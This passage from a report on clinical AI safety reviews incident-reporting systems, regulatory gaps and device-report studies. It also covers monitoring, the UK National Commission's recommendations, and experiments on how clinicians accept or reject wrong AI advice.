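| LFPSE (England) | Healthcare staff | Any patient safety incident, including near misses | Staff may not know that software was involved |
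| Yellow Card (UK) | Clinicians, patients and the public | Suspected problems with medicines and medical devices | Some AI tools are not devices, and many clinicians do not know that the scheme covers those that are |
| MAUDE (US) | Mainly manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices | Some AI tools are not devices, and a wrong answer may not count as a malfunction |
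| PSOs (US) | Hospitals, voluntarily | Any patient safety incident | Confidentiality limits who can learn from the report |
| Model monitoring | The hospital or the manufacturer | Changes in a tool's output or accuracy | It reveals trends more readily than individual incidents |

### Tools that fall outside device reporting

Since 2016, American law has not counted certain decision-support software as a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the law in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these conditions:

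1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

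The mammogram tool fails the first condition because it analyses an image, so it is a device and its manufacturer has to file reports. Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition. But an LLM assistant that reads a patient's notes, suggests a treatment to a doctor and cites the guideline it relied on could meet all four, in which case nobody would have a duty to tell the FDA if it suggested the wrong drug.

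The revised guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

AI scribes that only draft notes generally fall outside device regulation too, because the same law excludes software for administration and record-keeping. The UK position is similar. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health technology news article, describes recent guidance on ambient voice technology, under which the MHRA does not regulate a product as a device if its sole purpose is to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

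In the ECRI survey, the AI tools that respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes (37%), decision support built into the EHR (31%) and LLM assistants or chatbots (31%). Device reporting covers image readers but probably excludes many of these tools, which leaves a large gap in incident reporting.

The fourth condition for FDA exemption, that the clinician can check the software, also affects how people see an incident. When a busy clinician does not check it and the patient is harmed, the incident may look like only a failure of judgment, and there is no device report of the software's possible role.

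### What the filed reports contain

MAUDE did not identify which devices used machine learning, so researchers studying such reports had to compile their own list. They took 508 devices from seven journal articles and a radiology database, then searched MAUDE for events reported between January 2015 and October 2021. They checked the approval documents and marketing material of every device that appeared for evidence of machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Two researchers classified each event independently and resolved disagreements with a third.

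Of the 266 events, 43 involved harm to a patient and 11 were near misses. Another 175 described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances. Problems with the data reaching the device were the main contributor to 218 events, or 82%.

Poor data seldom misled the AI in these 218 events. In 203 of them, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm moving without a command or a compression plate coming loose. In the other 15, it acquired flawed data, such as an image that cut off part of the breast or barely showed a known lesion. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

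The reports therefore contain more information about X-ray machines that use machine learning than about wrong advice to clinicians. The researchers traced 25 events mainly to errors in the algorithm, including inaccurate measurements, misread heart rhythms and unexpectedly high insulin doses. Cases like the invented mammogram would belong in this small group.

The study's other main finding was that problems with how people used the devices were 4.2 times as likely to harm patients as problems with the devices themselves (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Use problems contributed to only 18 events, but 10 of these (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 33 of 248 events (13%) for device problems.

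The direction of this result is plausible, but the reporting rules may exaggerate its size. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous mechanical fault even if nobody was hurt, whereas a clinician's harmless misuse of a device may not prompt a report. Harmless misuse would then be missing from the database, making misuse look more dangerous than it is.

Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities submitted 11, and the remaining 14 were voluntary. A manufacturer knows the device best but has an interest in how its failures are explained. In five reports, people received a "normal sinus rhythm" reading from a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack, and at least one delayed seeking emergency care because of it. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error because the labelling stated that the device did not detect heart attacks.

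That explanation described the label accurately but did not address how a frightened person would interpret "normal". An RCA2 team would have to look for the cause of the user's error, which might be the wording on the screen. One manufacturer of radiotherapy planning software partly did this when it wrote that its device had worked as designed but that it would consider usability improvements to prevent similar errors.

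Many reports contain too little information to judge the role of AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They considered 108 (25.2%) potentially related to AI and could not tell whether another 148 (34.5%) were.

Even the 108 reports were only "potentially" related to AI, so this study cannot show how often AI contributes to harm. It does show that reading the existing reports more carefully would not answer the question, because a reviewer cannot recover what the software displayed if the person reporting left it out.

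Pennsylvania offers a different kind of evidence because state law requires hospitals to report near misses as well as harmful events, whether or not a device was involved. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, carried out a preliminary exploration of AI-related events in the state's database, PA-PSRS. Taylor, a research scientist at the state's Patient Safety Authority, begins with the concerns that earlier authors have raised:

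- models trained on biased or incomplete data
- staff who rely too much on a tool's recommendations, or distrust it because they cannot see how it works
- wrong recommendations for patients whose records are incomplete or inaccurate
- too many notifications
- tools that hospitals introduce before anyone has tested them sufficiently

An incident report can capture only some of the causes of an AI-related incident. A nurse can describe a wrong recommendation or a flood of notifications, but is unlikely to know that the developer trained the model on unrepresentative data. Few people will report that they relied on the tool too much, because they would first have to recognise that they had. Even a database that covers every kind of tool will therefore be better at recording what happened than why it happened.

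### Four incidents and the evidence about them

Individual cases show how quickly a cause becomes attached to an incident, often before anyone has the evidence to support it.

One case in the MAUDE reports concerns software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A value of 1 means normal flow, and doctors usually regard 0.80 or below as a sign of a significant narrowing. For a patient who had already had a heart attack, the software returned values of 0.83 and 0.92, which suggested no significant narrowing. A second analysis gave one value below 0.50 and another of 0.74. The patient had further tests and an emergency procedure to open the arteries.

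The researchers classified this as an algorithm error, and the two contradictory results are good evidence that something went wrong in the calculation. But the software used machine learning only to trace the arteries on the scan. A separate physics-based model then calculated the blood flow. The fault could have been in either part, and the report did not determine which, or whether the false reassurance had affected the patient's care.

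A second report in the same database concerns radiotherapy planning software, which sets where a machine will aim radiation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a user working from home on a small laptop screen appears to have accidentally clicked a function that moved the target. The reviewer who approved the plan did not notice the change. The patient received the first treatment in the wrong place, with no reported ill effects.

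The incident was attributed to the user, which is believable. But that explanation leaves out why one stray click could move a radiation target without an obvious warning, and what the reviewer saw when approving the plan. Both are questions about the design of the software and the approval process. The incident may have had nothing to do with machine learning, even though it appears in a study of machine-learning devices.

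In 2025, a healthy young man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. *Fortune* reported that July that his medical record contained a false summary drafted by Annie, an AI assistant from Anima Health. According to the summary, he had type 2 diabetes and had gone to hospital with chest pain that was probably due to heart disease. He had actually gone with tonsillitis. The summary named the hospital as "Health Hospital" on "Care Road".

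The GP practice blamed human error, telling *Fortune* that a member of staff had spotted the mistake, become distracted, and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The practice's own account is the only public evidence for this. Anima pointed out that a person has to review every document before filing it.

Even if the account is right, it explains why the false summary stayed in the record, not how the software produced it. The invented hospital name looks like placeholder text, which might point to a software fault that could affect other patients. An investigator would want to see the original letter, identify the version of the tool, check other summaries from the same period, and ask why it was so easy to save the wrong version. The error came to light because the false diagnosis triggered an invitation and the patient knew it was wrong, whereas a missing diagnosis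 would not have triggered an invitation.

The fourth case concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI to it in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury in the roughly three years before this change. Since then, it had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people had been injured.

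Most of these reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients who had strokes after damage to an artery sued, claiming that the AI had contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which had since bought Acclarent, replied that the reports showed only that surgeons were using TruDi when the injuries occurred, and that there was no credible evidence that the system had caused them.

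The company is right that the reports alone don't establish that the navigation system caused the injuries. An artery can be injured in sinus surgery without any navigation error, and the increase in reports could partly reflect more operations, more hospitals using the system or more awareness of the problem. To compare how often reports occurred before and after the change, an investigator would need the number of operations in each period. To explain a single injury, they would need a record of where the screen showed the instrument and independent evidence of where it was. Still, reporting systems are best at prompting a search for such evidence, and a rise from eight reports to more than 100 is a good reason to look for it.

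### Why many incidents go unreported

In September 2025, the UK's MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which invited evidence on these problems. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses from patients, clinicians, hospitals, companies and others. Respondents complained of under-reporting, low awareness of schemes such as Yellow Card, and inconsistent reports, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Browne Jacobson found wide support among respondents for a central reporting system.

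The respondents volunteered, so they may be more concerned about AI than most, but their complaints fit the other evidence. Hospitals and other facilities submitted only 11 of the 266 reports in the MAUDE study. The VA's health IT team also relied mainly on clinicians choosing to report broken rules.

Several features of AI errors make them less likely to be reported. When a tool flags a harmless lump and the biopsy comes back clear, everyone can see the mistake, but doctors expect some false alarms and may not consider them incidents. When a tool misses a cancer, nobody knows until the disease becomes apparent. A clinician who accepted wrong advice from a tool may see the error as their own and, if they report it, may describe their decision but leave out what the software suggested.

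Investigators cannot reliably compare the safety of AI tools by counting incident reports, because under-reporting varies between tools. The number of reports depends on how many people use a tool, whether the law requires a report, how visible the tool's errors are and whether it has been in the news. A product with no reports may be safe, little used or exempt from reporting. A high count may even be a good sign if it means that a hospital's staff feel able to report incidents.

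### Finding errors by monitoring the tool

In model monitoring, the hospital or manufacturer tracks the tool's behaviour over time and investigates when it changes, so detection does not rely on anyone noticing a particular mistake. One method compares the tool's results with what doctors later establish about the patient. Another uses the output alone, such as the proportion of mammograms that the tool labels "benign" each week.

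The first method can reveal a weakness that staff reports would be unlikely to show, because a doctor can't know from one misleading alert that a tool is generally weaker than its manufacturer claimed. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis tool on hospital records and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the manufacturer's claim of 0.73 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

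Counting a tool's alerts can reveal a problem sooner than checking its predictions against diagnoses, because there is no need to wait for a diagnosis. In *Quantification of sepsis model alerts in 24 US hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The tool had difficulty distinguishing COVID-19 from the bacterial infections it was meant to detect. A count of alerts would have shown the increase, but hospitals would still have had to find out whether the tool was failing or the patients were sicker.

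Even with monitoring, a hospital may be unable to tell whether an update has made an AI tool worse. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women a year for breast cancer and 70 of them have it. If the old version of the tool misses 10% of cancers and the new version misses 15%, the expected number of missed cancers rises from seven a year to ten or eleven. The old version would miss ten or more in about one year in six by chance alone, so a hospital that counted ten could not be confident that the update had made the tool worse. It would also have to wait many months for the missed cancers to appear.

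If ten such hospitals pooled their results, the old version would miss about 70 cancers and the new one about 105. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Monitoring at a single hospital may therefore fail to detect a decline that would be obvious nationally. Pooling would work only if each hospital recorded which version read each image.

In the invented case, even pooled monitoring would not have protected this woman, because the hospital had installed the new version only six weeks before her mammogram. But it could have prompted the hospitals to review other women's images. Once someone reports her cancer, the hospital has a reason to check the version's performance. If monitoring detects a decline first, the hospital can search for patients like her.

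One industry organisation that responded to the National Commission wanted regulators to move from reacting to incidents towards actively monitoring products throughout their life. Another respondent, a public body, wanted routine monitoring to include root cause analysis of errors, false negatives and near misses. This would give investigators more cases in which nobody was hurt, which staff often find easier to discuss openly.

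### ECRI's reporting scheme

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving clinical AI. It asked clinicians, hospitals and risk managers to report any incident in which an AI tool created a risk, invented a fact or contributed to a medical error. ECRI says it will investigate and analyse the reports, which are confidential.

The scheme has two advantages over MAUDE for this purpose. It covers AI tools whether or not the law classes them as devices, so a hospital can report an AI scribe that left out an allergy. It also includes direct questions about AI, so the software's role is less likely to go unrecorded when an incident is filed under a heading such as "medication error".

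ECRI still depends on voluntary reports, and its own survey suggests that many hospitals would not know what to send. ECRI cannot require a manufacturer to disclose test results or version histories. A report that says only "the AI was wrong" would be as hard to interpret in ECRI's network as it is in MAUDE. It is too early to tell whether the network receives better information.

### The HSSIB investigation into ambient voice technology

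In England, HSSIB had only recently begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals when the National Commission reported in September 2026. The subject is well chosen because many of these tools fall outside device regulation. HSSIB can collect evidence from several hospitals without waiting for staff to link a patient's harm to a sentence that an AI scribe left out months earlier. Unlike ECRI, it can also compel people to give information.

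Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, also wants patients and professionals to have easy ways to raise concerns about AI. Patients could be particularly useful because they were at the consultation and can often read the note. The London man found a false diagnosis that had already passed through a human check.

### What the National Commission recommends

The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Those on reporting would change who reports, what they report and who can see it:

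- The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme.
- Manufacturers would report on the performance of AI devices more regularly, and would have a process for reporting a decline in performance or an emerging risk.
- Organisations would share more safety information with one another.
- The public would be able to search for safety information about a specific AI device, including adverse incidents.

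HTN describes the first three, along with fines for manufacturers that break the rules. The last appears in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), which also explains why the Commission supports continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives.

The recommendation on declining performance could help investigators most. Under an incident-based system, the manufacturer in the invented case might report nothing until somebody linked its software to a missed cancer. Under the Commission's proposal, it could report that the new version was worse at detecting a certain kind of cancer before anyone knew of a harmed patient. The warning would still have to reach the radiologists, which did not happen in the invented case.

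A searchable public record would let an investigator check whether other hospitals had reported the same problem. MAUDE already offers this in the United States, but studies of its contents show that access alone is not enough. If a third of the British reports also lacked the information needed to judge the AI's role, an investigator could find ten similar incidents and still not know whether they had the same cause. Requiring that information in each report is therefore at least as important as making the reports searchable.

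The Commission also found that many manufacturers classify their own AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk category of device, so regulators know little about the products' risks and benefits. It recommended changing how the MHRA defines and classifies devices. A stricter definition could bring more tools into device reporting, but tools still outside it would need another route, such as LFPSE.

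The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps. The MHRA has committed to issuing draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and will consult in 2027 on which products count as devices. The government will publish a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027.

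The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI devices under the regulator's supervision. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after they enter use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Until the new arrangements take effect, a British hospital that discovers an AI-related incident has to use existing routes. It can record the incident in LFPSE, send a Yellow Card if the tool is a device, and tell the manufacturer directly, naming the tool and its version each time.

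## How clinicians respond to wrong AI advice

Recording the tool and its version in a report does not establish whether the advice changed the clinician's decision. The invented radiologist, for example, could have reached "benign" without the tool. Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice cannot determine what happened in a particular case, but they give some idea of how often clinicians follow such advice and what makes them more likely to.

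Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using computerised decision support. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review of several medical specialties, in which clinicians gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis, which found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

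### How advice produces commission and omission errors

Commission errors can happen in two ways. Some clinicians start with the right answer and abandon it when the tool gives a different one. Others see the tool's answer first and give it too much weight in their later reasoning, which is called anchoring. Omission errors happen when the tool flags nothing and clinicians assume there is nothing to find.

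*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on commission errors in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that runs from clearly normal to probably cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

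Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, and the radiologists never read the same mammograms unaided. The correct suggestions probably helped produce some of the 79.7%, so the wrong ones probably did less harm than the 60-point gap suggests. The figures also combine all 12 wrong suggestions, so they do not show how often a falsely reassuring category, like the one in the invented case, misled a radiologist.

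Another simulated study from the same period, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), involved 223 health professionals. It reported that correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, which probably refers to odds, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without AI. Dratsch and colleagues could not compare wrong advice with no AI.

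In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions, while the researchers tracked their eye movements both times. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 mammograms without cancer.

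On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate (sensitivity) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. These were omission errors by experienced readers who had mostly been able to see the same cancers six weeks earlier.

The same readers did better with AI even on the mammograms that it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% with it and 21% without it. Less experienced clinicians may find false marks harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers gave the lowest possible suspicion score in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI.

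### What makes clinicians accept wrong advice

Part of the explanation is that a tool that marks some regions draws attention away from others. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, but they also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search efficient when the tool has marked the right place, but radiologists are less likely to find a cancer that is somewhere else.

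Taib and colleagues found that, on cancers the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI than without it, as expected (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second). This 6% reduction seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at the unmarked cancer and judged it harmless. An investigator should therefore not assume that a radiologist who followed the tool failed to look.

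Liu and colleagues report that users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by examining that spot, but checking a "benign" result for a whole mammogram means reading all of it, which is the work the tool was supposed to reduce.

People can follow advice that they do not particularly trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Asking clinicians in an interview whether they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how they use it.

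*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with an AI tool may therefore be exchanging one source of undue influence for another.

To study time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had limited time for half of the images in each round. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the experts also replaced correct estimates with wrong ones after seeing bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it left the final estimates further from the truth.

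Researchers often measure this kind of influence by the "weight of advice", which is the distance that someone moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk, in which the average weight was about 0.54. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which used a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

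Rosbach and colleagues treat this as anchoring, but a weight of 0.5 is a sensible way to combine two independent estimates that are about equally reliable. A clinician who gives the tool's answer that much weight has not necessarily been careless. Whether the weight was reasonable depends on how accurate the tool was for this kind of patient and what the hospital had told the clinician about it.

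Experience usually protects clinicians from wrong AI advice, but not reliably. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates. However, Taib and colleagues tested readers with a median of 14 years' experience, who still missed cancers that they had found before. A hospital that kept AI from junior clinicians would also lose the largest benefit. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI.

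Clinicians' confidence in an AI-assisted decision is a poor guide to its quality. In Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists, higher confidence while using the AI was associated with greater reliance on it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision-support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not match the tool's accuracy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes kept their rating of a mammogram but became more or less sure of it after seeing the AI's advice, mainly because they trusted the AI over their first judgment. The radiologist in the invented case could have reached "benign" alone, with some doubt, and then decided against comparing the earlier images because the tool agreed.

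### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice, and this harms patients too. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The experience that protects clinicians from wrong advice may therefore also lead them to dismiss good advice.

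One reason clinicians reject AI advice is that they saw the tool make a mistake early on. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a tool make an error, even though it was performing as well as could reasonably be expected. A radiologist who sees the software mark an obvious cyst as suspicious in its first week of use may discount its next mark, which could be a cancer.

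False alarms are also wrong advice, and ignoring them can be reasonable. The sepsis tool that performed poorly in external validation detected only a third of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88 times in 100. The other 12 patients had sepsis, and an investigator reviewing one of their cases would find a correct warning that the doctor ignored. Unless the investigator also considers the false alerts, the doctor's decision will look much worse than it was.

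Doctors may have rejected AI advice less visibly in one trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Blinded experts gave a median score of 76% to the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% to those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

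The doctors had access to a better answer than their own but mostly did not benefit from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that some wrote poor prompts and that others stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They did not test these explanations. If dismissal was the main reason, the doctors rejected good advice about as readily as the Cologne radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study accepted bad advice.

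Clinicians who reject a good AI tool's advice lose a measurable benefit. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had routinely overruled that AI, they would have lost much of the gain. After an incident like the invented one, a memo warning radiologists not to rely on the software might prevent a few commission errors but cause more missed cancers, because some radiologists would start to ignore its correct marks.

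Dismissed alerts may stay in the record, but advice that clinicians accepted often does not, so incident reports may lead hospitals to overestimate how often clinicians ignore good advice.

### Wrong advice from language models

An LLM can present a wrong diagnosis in a fluent paragraph, whereas an image-reading AI tool returns a mark or a label. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by such answers. The study recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three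 of the six cases.

Doctors given unaltered AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in half of the cases averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Because the errors appeared in only half of the cases, they probably lowered scores on those cases by about twice the average, or nearly 30 points. Some of the doctors may never have read the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

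The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the trained doctors safe. In an investigation, a certificate of AI training is weak evidence that a clinician would have caught a wrong answer, and more training alone is a doubtful remedy.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI advice in conditions closer to everyday practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen share, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

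The researchers also ran the AI in the background of the consultations where the doctor could not see it, and recorded what it would have suggested. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool. The doctors who could not see the AI made the same mistake without any influence from it, probably because the same misleading symptoms led both to the wrong diagnosis.

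The average effect of LLM assistance now looks positive. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise systematic reviews and meta-analyses from 2026, in which clinicians with an LLM outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also describe a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. A tool that helps doctors on average can still mislead them when it is wrong, so an average benefit does not rule the tool out as a cause of a particular incident.

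### Whether explanations help

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can spot a tool's mistakes. In a 2023 randomised study of written cases, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Even when the advice is mostly good, a visual explanation may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

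The form of an LLM's explanation seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no help. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

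Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The other two formats produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's own data on wrong advice give that conclusion little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step argument in 30.4% of cases and the single diagnosis in 30.6%. The benefit must have come mostly from cases where the model was right, which were more common with the step-by-step format (80%) than with a single diagnosis (75%).

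More worryingly, when the model listed five diagnoses and the first one and its explanation were wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis in 80.0% of cases. The list may have made it seem that the model had already weighed the alternatives. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, so a hospital might choose this format because it seems cautious.

Bokov and colleagues also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations from an LLM made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors. The clinician's behaviour depends on how convincing the explanation was, whether or not it accurately described how the model reached its answer, so an investigator needs the full text that the clinician saw and the order in which it appeared.

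### Repeated use, lost skill and tired checking

Most experiments last a few hours, but the radiologist in the invented case may have used the software every working day for a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

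The overall effect of a tool has two parts. The immediate effect is the benefit when someone first uses it, and the habituation effect is the change in that benefit with repeated use. Suppose a tool adds eight correct diagnoses per 100 patients when a doctor first uses it, but only five after six months. The immediate effect is then +8, the habituation effect is −3 and the overall effect is +5. A short trial would measure only the immediate effect.

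As users get used to an AI tool, they may check its advice less because it is usually right, or stop responding to its alerts. They may also learn when to rely on it, which increases its benefit. An investigator can ask which of these had happened in the department before the incident, since new and habitual users may respond differently to the same display.

Long use of AI software is a particular hazard when the software changes. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook changes in its performance after an update (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The invented radiologist was in a similar position, as the hospital had installed a weaker version six weeks earlier. The readers in the study had little experience with AI, so the experiment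 did not include this effect.

Clinicians may also become worse at working without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect, the difference in performance between someone who loses a tool after long use and someone who never had it. The main clinical evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopy in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared only procedures done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

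As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the study was not randomised, and the patients or the season may account for some of the fall. The study also cannot show whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. If radiologists lose skill in the same way, a tool could contribute to a missed cancer on a day when it was switched off. The phrase "what the radiologist would have seen without the tool" would also become ambiguous, because the radiologist's unaided skill might have been higher a year earlier. Liu and colleagues describe a related risk for trainees, "never-skilling", in which junior doctors who use AI from the start never learn to work without it.

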